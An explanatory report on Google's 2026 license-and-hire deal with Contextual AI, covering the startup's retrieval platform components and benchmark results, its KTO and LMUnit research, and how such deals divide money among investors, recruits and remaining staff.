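Agents also changed retrieval by deciding when to search and whether to search again, whereas the 2020 system searched once for every question, whether or not it needed to. Kiela called the agents' approach active retrieval and told O'Reilly that it was still RAG, with the agent as the generator. RAG is unlikely ever to become obsolete under that definition, but the term then also covers systems with no vectors and no trained retriever, where RAG 2.0 would have nothing to train jointly with the generator.

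Some of these systems work very well. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent search raw files with command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact words and patterns. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, this agent answered 80.0 percent correctly, while an agent that used a ready-made vector retriever answered 69.0 percent correctly. Both ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The whole test cost $1,016 with the command-line tools and $1,440 with the retriever.

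For 142 of the 176 questions that the agent with command-line tools alone got right, the vector retriever had already returned at least one relevant document, so finding one was often not the main difficulty. Command-line tools let an agent look for an exact phrase inside a document, check the surrounding lines and use a name it found there in the next search.

The agents ran on different software, which may explain part of the 11-point gap. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) also found that grep generally beat vector search on 116 questions about past conversations, but that the scores depended strongly on the agent software.

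The advantage also shrank as the collection grew. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection from 100,000 documents to 200,000, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and the cost more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, the agent answered 37.5 percent correctly and used 122 tool calls per question, up from 39.

An index avoids much of this repeated searching, so Kiela's argument about cost is strongest for very large collections. He told Madrona that customers could have a million documents or more. Qualcomm's tens of thousands of documents are within the range where searching files directly worked well, provided other software had first turned their circuit diagrams and tables into searchable text.

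## The components of Contextual AI's platform

No public source identifies which technology Google licensed. The technology Contextual AI had available to license is better documented, because the company described most of its platform publicly and released some of its code and trained models.

One question can pass through all the main components. For example, a maintenance technician might ask how tight the bolts on a pump cover should be and whether a spare gasket is in stock. The bolt tightness is in the pump's manual, whose 2019 and 2024 editions give different figures, and the gasket stock is in the company's inventory database.

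### Parsing the manual

The platform processes the manual before the technician asks anything. It connects to the company's file storage, such as SharePoint or Google Drive, and a parser turns each document into text that software can search. A PDF mostly records where each character sits on the page, so the parser has to work out how to read two columns in order and which number in a table belongs to which bolt. If the page is a scan, the parser also has to recognize the characters.

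Singh's *Benchmarking Contextual RAG Agents*, a post about the platform at its general release in January 2025, describes a parser that tracks section headings and indexes diagrams along with the text. Without a heading that mentions the pump cover, for example, someone reading the instruction "tighten to 25 newton-meters" wouldn't know what to tighten.

A parsing mistake is hard to catch later. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 systems and describes one parser that dropped a label and its 25 percent weight from a chart but kept the labels and scores around them. If the same thing happened to the torque table, the rest of the system would work from a wrong figure that looked normal.

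By the time Google Cloud published its case study, Contextual AI was using two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to take in documents. Google already owned that part of the component, but Contextual AI could still license the software around the models.

### Searching and reranking

When a user asks a question, several retrievers search at once. Kiela told NVIDIA that the company almost never relied on a single method, because methods have complementary strengths. Vector search suits text and PDFs. For a video, the system might use a graph that records the order of events.

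The retrievers return far more passages than the generator needs, so a reranker narrows them down. In one of the company's tests, it cut 100 passages to eight. A retriever can search millions of passages quickly because it has already converted each one into a vector, but it computes those vectors without using the question. A reranker processes the question and each passage together, which is usually more accurate but too slow for more than a short list.

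Both editions of the manual give a torque for the same bolts, so relevance alone does not settle the technician's question. In March 2025 Contextual AI (2025) launched what it called the first reranker that follows instructions. Customers could tell it in ordinary language to favor recent documents, or to put internal documents above a distributor's messages. According to Contextual AI's *Instruction-following reranker now Generally Available*, the model ranks by relevance first and by the instruction second. If told to favor recent documents, it should rank the 2024 manual above the 2019 one, but it shouldn't rank a new sales brochure above an old manual that contains the answer. The company advised customers to specify the period they meant instead of using phrases like "this year".

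The second version came in three sizes, with about 1, 2 and 6 billion parameters. In *Open-Sourcing Reranker v2*, Halal and Agrawal reported that all three followed instructions about dates and sources better than every other reranker they tested. They had built the three test sets themselves, but released them so that others could check the results.

### Querying the database

The number of gaskets in stock changes every day and isn't in any manual. To find it, the system has to query a database in SQL, the standard language for doing so. The main difficulty is usually working out which of many tables and columns the question refers to, because their names are often obscure.

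Agrawal and Nguyen, in *Open-Sourcing the Best Local Text-to-SQL System*, describe how Contextual AI's system handled this:

1. It gives a language model a description of the tables, with sample values from each column and one example of a question and its query.
2. The model writes many different queries for the same question. One experiment used 1,024.
3. The system runs them all and discards any that produce an error.
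4. A second model estimates how likely each remaining query and its result are to be correct.
5. The system combines that estimate with the probability that the first model gave the query, and picks the query with the highest score.

The company trained the second model by showing it one correct query among 15 wrong ones. The company chose wrong queries that the first model was especially likely to write, so the second model learned to spot plausible mistakes. Selecting queries with the second model worked much better than picking the most common result.

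The whole system could run on a customer's own machines with open models, but writing and running so many queries was expensive.

### Writing a grounded answer

The generator now has the relevant passages and the stock count. Even with these, general language models often make mistakes. They may give a torque typical of the thousands of pumps described in their training data instead of the one in the passages.

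Contextual AI trained its grounded language model to rely on the documents it is given instead of what it learned earlier. An answer is grounded if those documents support all of its claims. If a technician asks about a pump that the documents don't cover, the model should reply that it doesn't know. The model adds citations as it writes, so the technician can check its answers against the manual. Contextual AI's *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world* also describes a setting that turns off conversational commentary, which can be helpful but may not come from the documents.

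The company built this model on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, according to Singh. Google Cloud names an earlier version, Llama 3.1 70B. The company may have changed versions, or one account may be wrong. Contextual AI had first thought it might need to build a model from scratch, but using Llama let it concentrate on the later stages of training.

It also built a separate model on Llama to check answers for unsupported claims. Its internal method for measuring groundedness splits an answer into claims and checks each one. It would check "Tighten the bolts to 25 newton-meters" and "there are three gaskets in stock" separately, so a correct torque would not offset an invented stock count.

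VentureBeat's *Contextual AI's new AI model crushes GPT-4o in accuracy* gives the company's reported score on FACTS, a Google benchmark of grounded answers, as 88 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 78.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. FACTS disqualifies answers that don't address the request, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. But it measures only whether an answer follows from the document, so it wouldn't penalize a model for repeating a wrong torque value from a badly parsed table.

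### The results of January 2025

Singh reported results on four public tests when the platform became generally available. The margins below are in points.

| Test | What it measures | Contextual AI | Closest rival named | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench | Accuracy of text, tables and reading order taken from document pages | 87.0 | LlamaParse Premium | 4.6 |
| BEIR | How near the top a reranker puts relevant documents | 61.2 | Voyage-v2, 58.3 | 2.9 |
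| BIRD | Share of SQL queries that return the right result | 73.5% | None | |
| RAG-QA Arena | Quality of the whole system's answers | 71.2% | Cohere's search models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66.8% | 4.4 |

Singh calls the last margin "a 5.4% improvement", but 71.2 is 4.4 higher than 66.8, or 6.6 percent higher in relative terms. The simplest explanation is an arithmetic or typing error.

RAG-QA Arena is the only one of the four that tests the system from question to answer. A language model compares each answer with one written by a person, and the system's score is its share of wins plus half its share of ties. A score of 71.2 percent means that the judge preferred the system's answers to the human ones much more often than the reverse. Contextual AI ran the comparison itself but took some care to make it fair. Every system retrieved 100 passages, kept eight and used the same instructions.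 Each also wrote answers of about 60 words, because automated judges tend to favor long ones.

### Where the benchmarks stood in 2026

These results were more than a year old when Google made the deal, and other systems had improved quickly.

On OmniDocBench, the leading parsers now score almost 97. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.87 for TeleOCR and 96.83 for Xiaomi's own system, both built on models of about a billion parameters. These scores can't be compared directly with Contextual AI's, which is about ten points lower, because the benchmark has changed since January 2025. According to *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), scores are comparable only within the same version. LlamaIndex, which makes the rival parser LlamaParse, considers the benchmark nearly saturated, with top scores too close to the maximum to distinguish good systems.

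Document parsing is still an unsolved problem. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tested parsers on 1,475 newly generated pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and one that someone had photographed or shared as a compressed screenshot. The best average score was 79.69 out of 100. One parser, TeleOCR, scored 87.16 on clean pages but 69.08 on the photographed and shared ones, which are probably closer to what a technician finds in a workshop.

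The text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD shows most clearly how far Contextual AI's technology had fallen behind. The company's system led the leaderboard in February 2025, with 73.50 percent on the development set and 75.63 percent on the test set, according to Contextual AI's *Contextual-SQL Reward Model*. Before the deal, Google Cloud had already reported 76.13 percent with a single model. Google Research reached 80.04 percent with Gemini-SQL2 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The top score later rose to 82 percent, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*.

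BIRD's answer key is also unreliable. Earlier researchers found mistakes in 52.8 percent of the development questions they checked. One training question asks for directors of "at least 10" films, while the accompanying hint defines this as more than 10. In *ReViSQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore compared systems on corrected questions. Contextual AI's system scored 75.10 percent and their own scored 93.17 percent, just above an estimated 92.96 percent for human experts. A cheaper version of their system scored 83.43 percent for less than a cent per question, while Contextual AI's cost about 38 cents.

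On a harder set of database questions, Contextual AI's system answered 11.11 percent correctly, while the new system answered 46.67 percent correctly. Contextual AI's Agrawal and Nguyen had already written that real business databases, with thousands of columns and messy data, were a different scale of challenge from BIRD.

The reranker held up better, at least through 2025. Halal and Agrawal reported that its second version matched the largest Qwen3-Reranker model on BEIR at a lower cost. They also criticized BEIR for including tasks that have little to do with answering questions, such as matching an argument with its counterargument. Meanwhile, MongoDB, which owns Voyage, reported that its newer reranker was 1.85 percent better than the one Contextual AI had beaten.

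By 2026 researchers were also testing rerankers on harder problems. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their reranker on questions that need several documents, on long stories and on records of past conversations. On one set of multi-document questions, it put 77.4 percent of the relevant passages in its top five, versus 66.4 percent for a Qwen reranker of the same size. Their main comparison did not include Contextual AI's reranker, so its rank on these newer tests is unknown.

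It is also unclear how the platform as a whole would now do on RAG-QA Arena. By the time of the deal, the models it beat there, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were several generations behind their newest successors. Google is unlikely to have paid for the lead Contextual AI held in January 2025. The platform's separate parts, particularly the reranker, could still have been worth licensing, but the old scores are poor evidence of their value.

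### KTO and learning from thumbs-up labels

Contextual AI also worked on training models from people's reactions. The usual method requires ranked pairs, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A popular technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs are expensive to collect, and people using software at work rarely produce them, since they are more likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer.

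*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to train a model from such clicks. Ethayarajh, from Stanford University, was an intern at Contextual AI, and Kiela was a co-author. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and that losses usually weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

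KTO first measures how much more probable training has made an answer:

r = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the question, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this training began. If r is positive, the answer has become more probable. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, depends on the label:

Thumbs up: loss = λ − λ × σ(β(r − z))

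Thumbs down: loss = λ − λ × σ(β(z − r))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference point z is the average r for the answers the model now tends to write, so it measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ can give good and bad examples different weights. The loss falls when r is above z for a good answer or below z for a bad one.

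When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, a good answer for which r is 2 and z is 1 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.5), or about 0.38. If the model had made all its answers more probable in the same crude way, z would also have risen to 2 and the loss would be 0.50. Such a general shift does little to lower the loss, so the model has to learn what made the good answer good.

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z from a batch of examples by pairing each question with the answer to a different question, because computing z exactly would mean generating many new answers at every step. They set the estimate to zero if it comes out negative.

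In their main comparison of KTO with DPO, the researchers started from the same model, Zephyr, and used the same feedback data for both methods. For KTO, they split each ranked pair into one good example and one bad one.

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with one answer per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
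| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

The gain of 13.5 points on GSM8K is striking because KTO discards the information about which answers were paired. The gains on general knowledge and programming were less than a point. The last column, which matters most for a business that collects clicks, shows an experiment in which the model was trained on only one answer to each question. It had half as much data and no pairs, but it still did much better than DPO in mathematics and reasoning.

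When GPT-4 judged the answers of three Llama models, KTO alone beat DPO alone at every size, significantly so at 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. KTO also did about as well as DPO when ordinary fine-tuning came first.

KTO also worked with very uneven feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90 percent of the good examples for one Llama model, gave the remaining good ones more weight, and still got better results than with DPO. This is useful if customers complain much more often than they praise.

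KTO may work well partly because it largely ignores examples that are very far from what the model would write. This helps when those examples are mislabeled, as some are, but others may be difficult cases that the model needs to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no loss of this kind is best for every purpose.

They released their code and models, so other researchers could use the method without going through Contextual AI. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts KTO to make reasoning models' answers more factual.

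### LMUnit and tests in ordinary language

A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) tests answers with questions in ordinary language, an idea borrowed from programming, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program. For the pump, one question could be whether the answer gives the torque from the 2024 edition, another whether it cites the manual, and a third whether it reports the number of gaskets.

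LMUnit is a language model that reads a question, an answer and one test, and scores how well the answer passes. It does not simply choose a whole number. It assigns a probability to each possible score and takes the average:

score = Σ k × P(k)

Here k is a possible score from 0 to 6 and P(k) is its probability. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a score of 5 and 0.3 to a score of 4, the result is 4.7. Another answer might get 4.4, so a developer can compare answers more finely than with whole-number scores.

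The company trained LMUnit on three tasks at once: writing an explanation and a score, matching ratings in the training data, and giving the better of two answers a higher score. The data combined published human judgments with examples from other models, including answers written to pass or fail particular tests.

On Flask, a benchmark for detailed grading, the largest version's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. On RewardBench, it picked the better of two answers 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for GPT-4o. Singh wrote that LMUnit matched or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RewardBench, InfoBench and LFQA, but the research paper reports a lower InfoBench score for the largest LMUnit (89.0 percent) than for GPT-4o (92.8 percent) or Claude (91.6 percent).

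In studies with people, experts agreed with each other more often when they judged answers against explicit tests, and developers found more errors in their systems. LMUnit can explain its scores, but its average over three benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 70.0 when it did, and further training raised it only to 71.1. Automatically written tests for individual questions also worked worse than a fixed set of general tests on matters such as accuracy and safety, so a pump company would still need someone who understood pumps to write its specific checks.

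### What was open and what Google might have licensed

Anyone, including Google, can write software that uses the ideas in the public KTO and LMUnit papers without a deal with Contextual AI, unless a patent covers them. The LMUnit code carries the MIT license, which allows commercial use.

Contextual AI sometimes used the term "open source" more loosely. Anyone could download the trained weights of its second reranker, but the license for the smallest version forbids commercial use (Halal and Agrawal, 2025, *Contextual AI Reranker v2 1B*). A company would have needed the owner's permission to put that model into a product, so the reranker is the clearest example of something Google could already inspect but might still have had to pay for.

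| Component | What was public | What a license could add |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Paper, code and trained models | Probably nothing |
| LMUnit | Paper and code | Later unpublished improvements |
| Reranker | Trained weights and test sets | Permission for commercial use, and the training code |
| Database queries | Code and the weights of the model that picks a query | Later unpublished improvements |
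| Grounded language model | General description and access through a service | Trained weights, data and the training recipe |
| Document parser | General description and test results | Source code |

Trained weights can save a buyer time and computing power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated that their training experiments for LMUnit took 40,000 hours of graphics processor time. This is a small amount for Google, so the saving alone would not explain a payment of $80 million or more.

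Contextual AI's unpublished work may have been harder to replace than what it had described publicly. The company had built test sets from the kinds of failures it saw in customers' documents, and it had worked out how to tune the retriever and generator together. It could license its own code and data, but normally not files belonging to Qualcomm or another customer. Some of the most useful knowledge may not have been written down. People who have trained a reranker know which experiments failed and which shortcuts caused trouble later, and Google was hiring more than 20 of the company's researchers.

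The grounded language model was the company's best-known component, but its weights may have been among the less useful things for Google to license. The model was built on Llama, so Meta's terms still applied, and Google already had its own model, Gemini. The data and methods used to train Llama to base its answers on a supplied document, such as a manual, could have been more useful, since Google could try them on its own models.

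## How a license-and-hire deal moves people, technology and money

Google could probably have hired the researchers without paying Contextual AI anything. Contextual AI was a California company, and California law generally lets people leave for another employer. But large technology companies had been paying startups for their engineers since well before the AI boom.

In *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) asked why buyers acquired startups instead of just hiring their engineers. After interviewing entrepreneurs, investors, buyers' representatives and lawyers in Silicon Valley, they concluded that the main reason was social norms, backed by the threat of informal sanctions. A founder who abandons investors may have trouble raising money from them again. Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) gave another reason. A buyer could pay the newcomers more than its existing engineers and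 explain the difference as payment for their shares in the startup.

In the older acquihire, the startup had usually failed to raise more money and was close to shutting down. The buyer took it over, kept the engineers and often dropped the product. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) describe two pools of money in such a deal. One went to the startup's shareholders, in return for their shares or some of the company's assets and a promise not to sue. The other went to the engineers over several years, to give them a reason to stay. Buyers sometimes paid partly in their own shares and asked key people to earn them again by staying on, according to Cooley GO's *What to know before acquihiring a team*.

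A buyer with a fixed budget had to divide it between the two pools, and the engineers and investors wanted opposite splits. In 2013, Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for the split, but they predicted that investors would come to expect their money back.

### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

The modern form keeps both pools, but the buyer no longer purchases the company. It dates from March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the 70 employees of Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi. The recruits included two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before at a valuation of $4 billion, so it was not a typical candidate for an acquihire. But Suleyman said that it had not found an effective business model, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million*.

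Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $620 million for a license and about $30 million to waive legal claims over the hiring, or about $650 million in total. The most detailed public account of the agreements is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviewed the deal as a possible merger.

| Part of the deal | Microsoft and Inflection | Google and Contextual AI |
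|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Most of 70 employees | More than 20 researchers |
| License | Non-exclusive, $620 million | Scope and exclusivity undisclosed |
| Waiver of claims | From the company and its shareholders, about $30 million | Not reported |
| Credit | Microsoft enlarged an existing credit line and loosened its terms | Not reported |
| Technical help afterwards | From former Inflection staff now at Microsoft | Not reported |

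The buyer signs an employment contract with each recruit, so the recruits' pay never passes through the startup. According to Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, buyers usually spread this pay over time to keep the team together.

The hiring company needs a license because the startup still owns its code and patents after the employees who created them leave. Microsoft's license covered Inflection's intellectual property as of the date of the agreement. It also gave Microsoft some protection if former Inflection staff did similar work later. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, said possible lawsuits by Inflection's investors were one reason Microsoft paid for the rights.

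A waiver covers legal claims over the hiring itself. Even where employees are free to leave, a startup might accuse a departing founder of recruiting colleagues while still in charge, or accuse the new employer of taking trade secrets. At Inflection, both the company and its shareholders gave up their claims. The shareholders presumably had some bargaining power, since Microsoft would have wanted their agreement. Google had the same reasons to want a waiver from Contextual AI and probably got one, but no report mentions it.

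Under the other two agreements, Microsoft assigned some of its new employees to give Inflection technical support for a while, and Inflection could draw on a $140 million credit line, partly to pay for Microsoft's services.

### From the license fee to the shareholders

Inflection used the license fee to pay its investors. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported that the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer, among others, would get 1.5 times what they had invested. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* gives 1.5 times only for investors in the first large round, and 1.1 times for those in the $1.3 billion round. The investors also kept their shares.

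These multiples seem too high for a payment of $650 million, since 1.1 times the $1.3 billion round is $1.43 billion. But some of that round was cloud credit instead of cash, and Microsoft was one of the investors, so Inflection may have had to pay out much less. It may also have used money it already had. Nobody has published the full calculation.

Inflection kept its technology, appointed Sean White, formerly of Mozilla, as chief executive, and switched its focus from consumers to businesses. It needed less computing power, so it tried to offload some and sought a partial refund from its supplier, CoreWeave. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, told Hu and Varghese that the company would be "a shell of its former self".

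### What Contextual AI's shareholders might receive

Alphabet's payment belongs to Contextual AI. The company's directors could keep it to run the business, use it to buy back shares or distribute it to shareholders.

Startup investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, the right to be paid back before founders and employees receive anything for their ordinary shares. A one-times preference equals the sum originally invested. Standard US venture capital terms apply the preference when a company is sold, or when it sells or exclusively licenses nearly all its assets. These terms do not cover a non-exclusive license. If Google took one, the payment may not have triggered the preference, in which case the investors would have had to negotiate a distribution.

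Contextual AI's real share terms are not public, and neither is any distribution it has made. The table below is only an illustration. It assumes that:

- investors put in $20 million in the seed round and $80 million in the Series A
- every investor has a simple one-times preference, all rank equally, and none takes a further share after being repaid
- the company applies the preference to whatever it distributes
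- there are no debts, taxes or fees to pay first

The cases in which the company keeps money use $20 million, an arbitrary figure.

| Payment from Alphabet | Kept by the company | Seed investors | Series A investors | Founders and employees | Investors' return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Nothing | $16 million | $64 million | Nothing | $0.80 |
| $80 million | $20 million | $12 million | $48 million | Nothing | $0.60 |
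| $100 million | Nothing | $20 million | $80 million | Nothing | $1.00 |
| $100 million | $20 million | $16 million | $80 million less $16 million, or $64 million | Nothing | $0.80 |

Founders and employees get nothing for their shares in any of these cases, because investors are paid first, up to $100 million. They would receive money only if the company distributed more than that, for example by adding cash it already had. If it paid out $110 million, they would share $10 million. They still have a stake in any money the company keeps, because they still own shares in it, but that money may be gone by the time anyone can sell those shares.

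The result also depends on which investors are paid first. If the Series A investors came first, they would take all of an $80 million distribution and the seed investors would get nothing. Greycroft, Bain Capital Ventures and Lightspeed invested in both rounds, so the order would matter less to them than to an investor that had joined only the seed round.

By PitchBook's 2024 estimate, Series A investors owned about 13 percent of the company. Without any preference, every share would receive an equal payment, and these investors would get about $10.5 million of an $80 million distribution instead of $64 million. Most of the rest would probably go to founders and employees.

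By the same estimate, expectations for the company may have fallen far. If investors together owned a third of it, which is a guess, a sale at the estimated $609 million valuation would have brought founders and employees about $400 million. Alphabet paid far less than that valuation, though founders and employees kept their shares in the remaining company.

Bloomberg Law's figure would be enough to repay the investors in full, which the money-back rule predicted by Coyle and Polsky would require. If Babu and Cai's figures are right, the company would have to add some of its own cash to do so. Nobody has said whether the two sides set the price with repayment in mind.

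### The price per researcher

Alphabet paid Contextual AI at most about $5 million per recruit, and probably less, since more than 20 people moved and some of the money was for technology. By the same crude measure, Microsoft paid Inflection at least $9 million per recruit, a figure that assumes all 70 of Inflection's employees moved.

The researchers' pay is separate from this money. It comes from the second pool, whose size is undisclosed and could be larger or smaller than the payment to the company. A researcher who also owned Contextual AI shares might receive money from both, but in the illustration those shares would pay nothing.

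### Why not simply buy the company?

Speed is one reason to structure a deal this way. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) reports that the deals of 2024 and 2025 took weeks to agree, much less time than most mergers. The buyer of a whole company has to check its contracts, debts and disputes, and a large purchase also has to wait for antitrust review. A delay of a few months can matter a lot when rival laboratories are trying to hire the same people.

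A buyer can also choose whom to hire. Google hired perhaps a quarter of Contextual AI's employees. If it had bought the company, it would have had to find work for the salespeople and support staff or pay to let them go.

The company also keeps its obligations. Shareholders often prefer a sale of shares because it passes those obligations to the buyer, according to CRV's *Acquihire explained*. Contextual AI had promised to support customers whose engineers relied on its answers. Under a license, it must still deal with any dispute about a bad answer or a broken contract, except claims about Google's own conduct.

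Google could also have avoided most of the obligations by buying selected assets, but Contextual AI would then have needed permission to keep using the software it had sold. Under a non-exclusive license, Contextual AI can keep using its software without Google's permission.

Google may not have wanted those customers anyway. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought no material synergies, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Inflection's chatbot or its users. Google similarly had its own service for connecting models to business data. Contextual AI also sold its platform through Amazon's online store and had Snowflake, another seller of data systems, as an investor. Both relationships would probably have been harder to maintain under Google's ownership.

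A startup gets paid sooner through a license than through a sale, and the deal is less likely to fall through. Employees may leave while regulators investigate a proposed sale, and if the sale is then blocked, the company can end up with neither the money nor the staff. The founders also get a better-funded place to work. According to the CMA, Microsoft's deal with Inflection let the startup's former team continue working on consumer AI with Microsoft's funding while the remaining company pursued business customers.

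### How much of it is about avoiding review

Broughman and colleagues think buyers chose this form to get around antitrust law, rather than for speed or cost. Inflection and the next few targets had each been valued at $1 billion or more and were not about to shut down. Deals of that size, they argue, would have justified the expense of a normal acquisition. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) also describes acqui-hiring's change from a way of salvaging failed startups to a structure for multibillion-dollar deals.

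Competition on the Merits replies that US agencies can investigate a deal even if nobody has reported it to them. On this view, the buyer can be sure of closing quickly, and the agencies have to challenge the deal after it closes. Courts then tend to ask for evidence of actual harm instead of a prediction.

A buyer that skips the review before a deal gains a legal advantage, because the agencies then have to act after the deal is done. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. They disagree mostly about whether buyers would have chosen a license-and-hire deal without that advantage. Some probably would have, given the deal's other benefits.

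In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Fridman suggests a way to test whether a license-and-hire deal is only a means of avoiding review. If it is, the license fee should be about what the buyer would have paid for the whole company, minus the expected cost of the review. Alphabet's payment was far below Contextual AI's estimated value in 2024, so either the company had lost most of that value or Google was paying for much less than the whole company. The second explanation would make the deal look less like a disguised purchase, but nobody outside knows what the company was worth in May 2026.

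The deal's size also makes avoiding review a weaker explanation here than it was for Inflection. According to Torys, the US agencies review most deals worth more than $133.9 million before they close, and this one was worth $100 million. Avoiding review would matter more as a motive if buying all of Contextual AI would have cost much more than the license.

### The people who stay behind

The main objection on behalf of employees is that the buyer and the founders choose who benefits. In an ordinary sale, everyone with shares is paid under the same rules, even if some get little. In a license-and-hire deal, the people who leave get new jobs and new shares, while their former colleagues keep shares in a company that has just lost its leaders. Fridman says the former colleagues' shares are often wiped out, and quotes an investor who compares the remaining company to a "ghost ship".

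*The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, by the venture capital firm Founder Collective, counts about 300 people who moved to large technology companies in such deals and about 150 who were left at the startups. At Contextual AI, most people probably stayed, around 70 if the company still had about 95 employees. That is a better start than Adept had after Amazon hired about two-thirds of its staff in 2024. By August 2025, only four people still worked at Adept, according to Haekens.

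One reply is that the researchers could have left anyway. If Google had hired them without a deal, Contextual AI would have lost the same people and received nothing. Broughman and colleagues, who are critical of these deals, accept that offering a competitor's employee a high salary to leave is good for competition, and that everyone may gain from an older-style acquihire when the startup would otherwise have closed.

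In the illustration, if Google had bought the whole of Contextual AI for $80 million to $100 million, employees would also have received nothing for their shares, and they would no longer own them. At that price, the investors' liquidation preference harms employees more than the choice between a license and a sale. Under the license deal, they still own shares in a business with customers and possibly some of Alphabet's money.

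But the price is open to negotiation, and the negotiators' interests may differ from the employees'. The National Law Review warns that a startup's directors often include people the buyer is hiring. Those directors have a duty to all the shareholders while also discussing their own pay.

Suppose a buyer is willing to spend $200 million in total on a company with Contextual AI's funding. If it pays $100 million to the startup and $100 million to the recruits, the investors get their money back and ordinary shareholders get nothing. If it pays $150 million to the startup and $50 million to the recruits, ordinary shareholders divide $50 million. Under the simple terms assumed above, investors get $100 million either way, so they have little reason to argue for the second split. The employees who are staying would benefit from it, but they are unlikely to take part in the negotiations. No evidence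 shows that anyone divided the money unfairly at Contextual AI, but the reports don't contain enough information to tell.

Nolan argued in a law review note about the older acquihires that courts should examine such decisions by directors more strictly because shareholders could be hurt. Investors can also protect themselves by contract. According to EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, some newer company charters treat a technology license combined with a mass transfer of staff as a liquidation, and give preferred shareholders a vote when too much of the money goes to executives. These clauses would help investors recover their money, but employees with ordinary shares would still be paid after them.

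## Alphabet's deals of this kind and what followed them

Google had made two much larger license-and-hire deals before it hired Contextual AI's researchers. In August 2024 it licensed technology from Character.AI, whose chatbots mimic real and fictional characters, and rehired the startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, described the license as non-exclusive. The Justice Department later reportedly looked into the deal.

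In July 2025 Google hired the leaders of Windsurf (formerly Codeium), which made an AI code editor. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* reports that Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others moved to Google. The table compares these deals with the one for Contextual AI.

| | Character.AI | Windsurf | Contextual AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date made public | August 2, 2024 | July 11, 2025 | May 19, 2026 |
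| Reported payment | $2.7 billion | About $2.4 billion | $80 million to $100 million |
| People hired | Shazeer, De Freitas and some of the research team | Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | More than 20 researchers, including Kiela |
| License | Non-exclusive, for language model technology | Non-exclusive, for some of the technology | Scope and exclusivity undisclosed |
| Purpose | More resources for the startup's products, by its own account | Coding models and product talent, in Sacra's view | None given |
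| The company since | Bankrupt in October 2026, auctioned by December | Agreed sale to Cognition three days later | Interim chief executive |

This list of Google's deals is incomplete. It leaves out Mechanize, for example, because the two sides were still negotiating in August 2026.

Alphabet's payment to Contextual AI was 3 to 4 percent of what Google paid in either of the earlier deals. The number of people hired doesn't explain the gap, since Google hired about twice as many from Windsurf but paid at least 24 times as much. The Windsurf payment works out to about $57 million per person hired ($2.4 billion for 42 people), compared with at most $5 million per person at Contextual AI.

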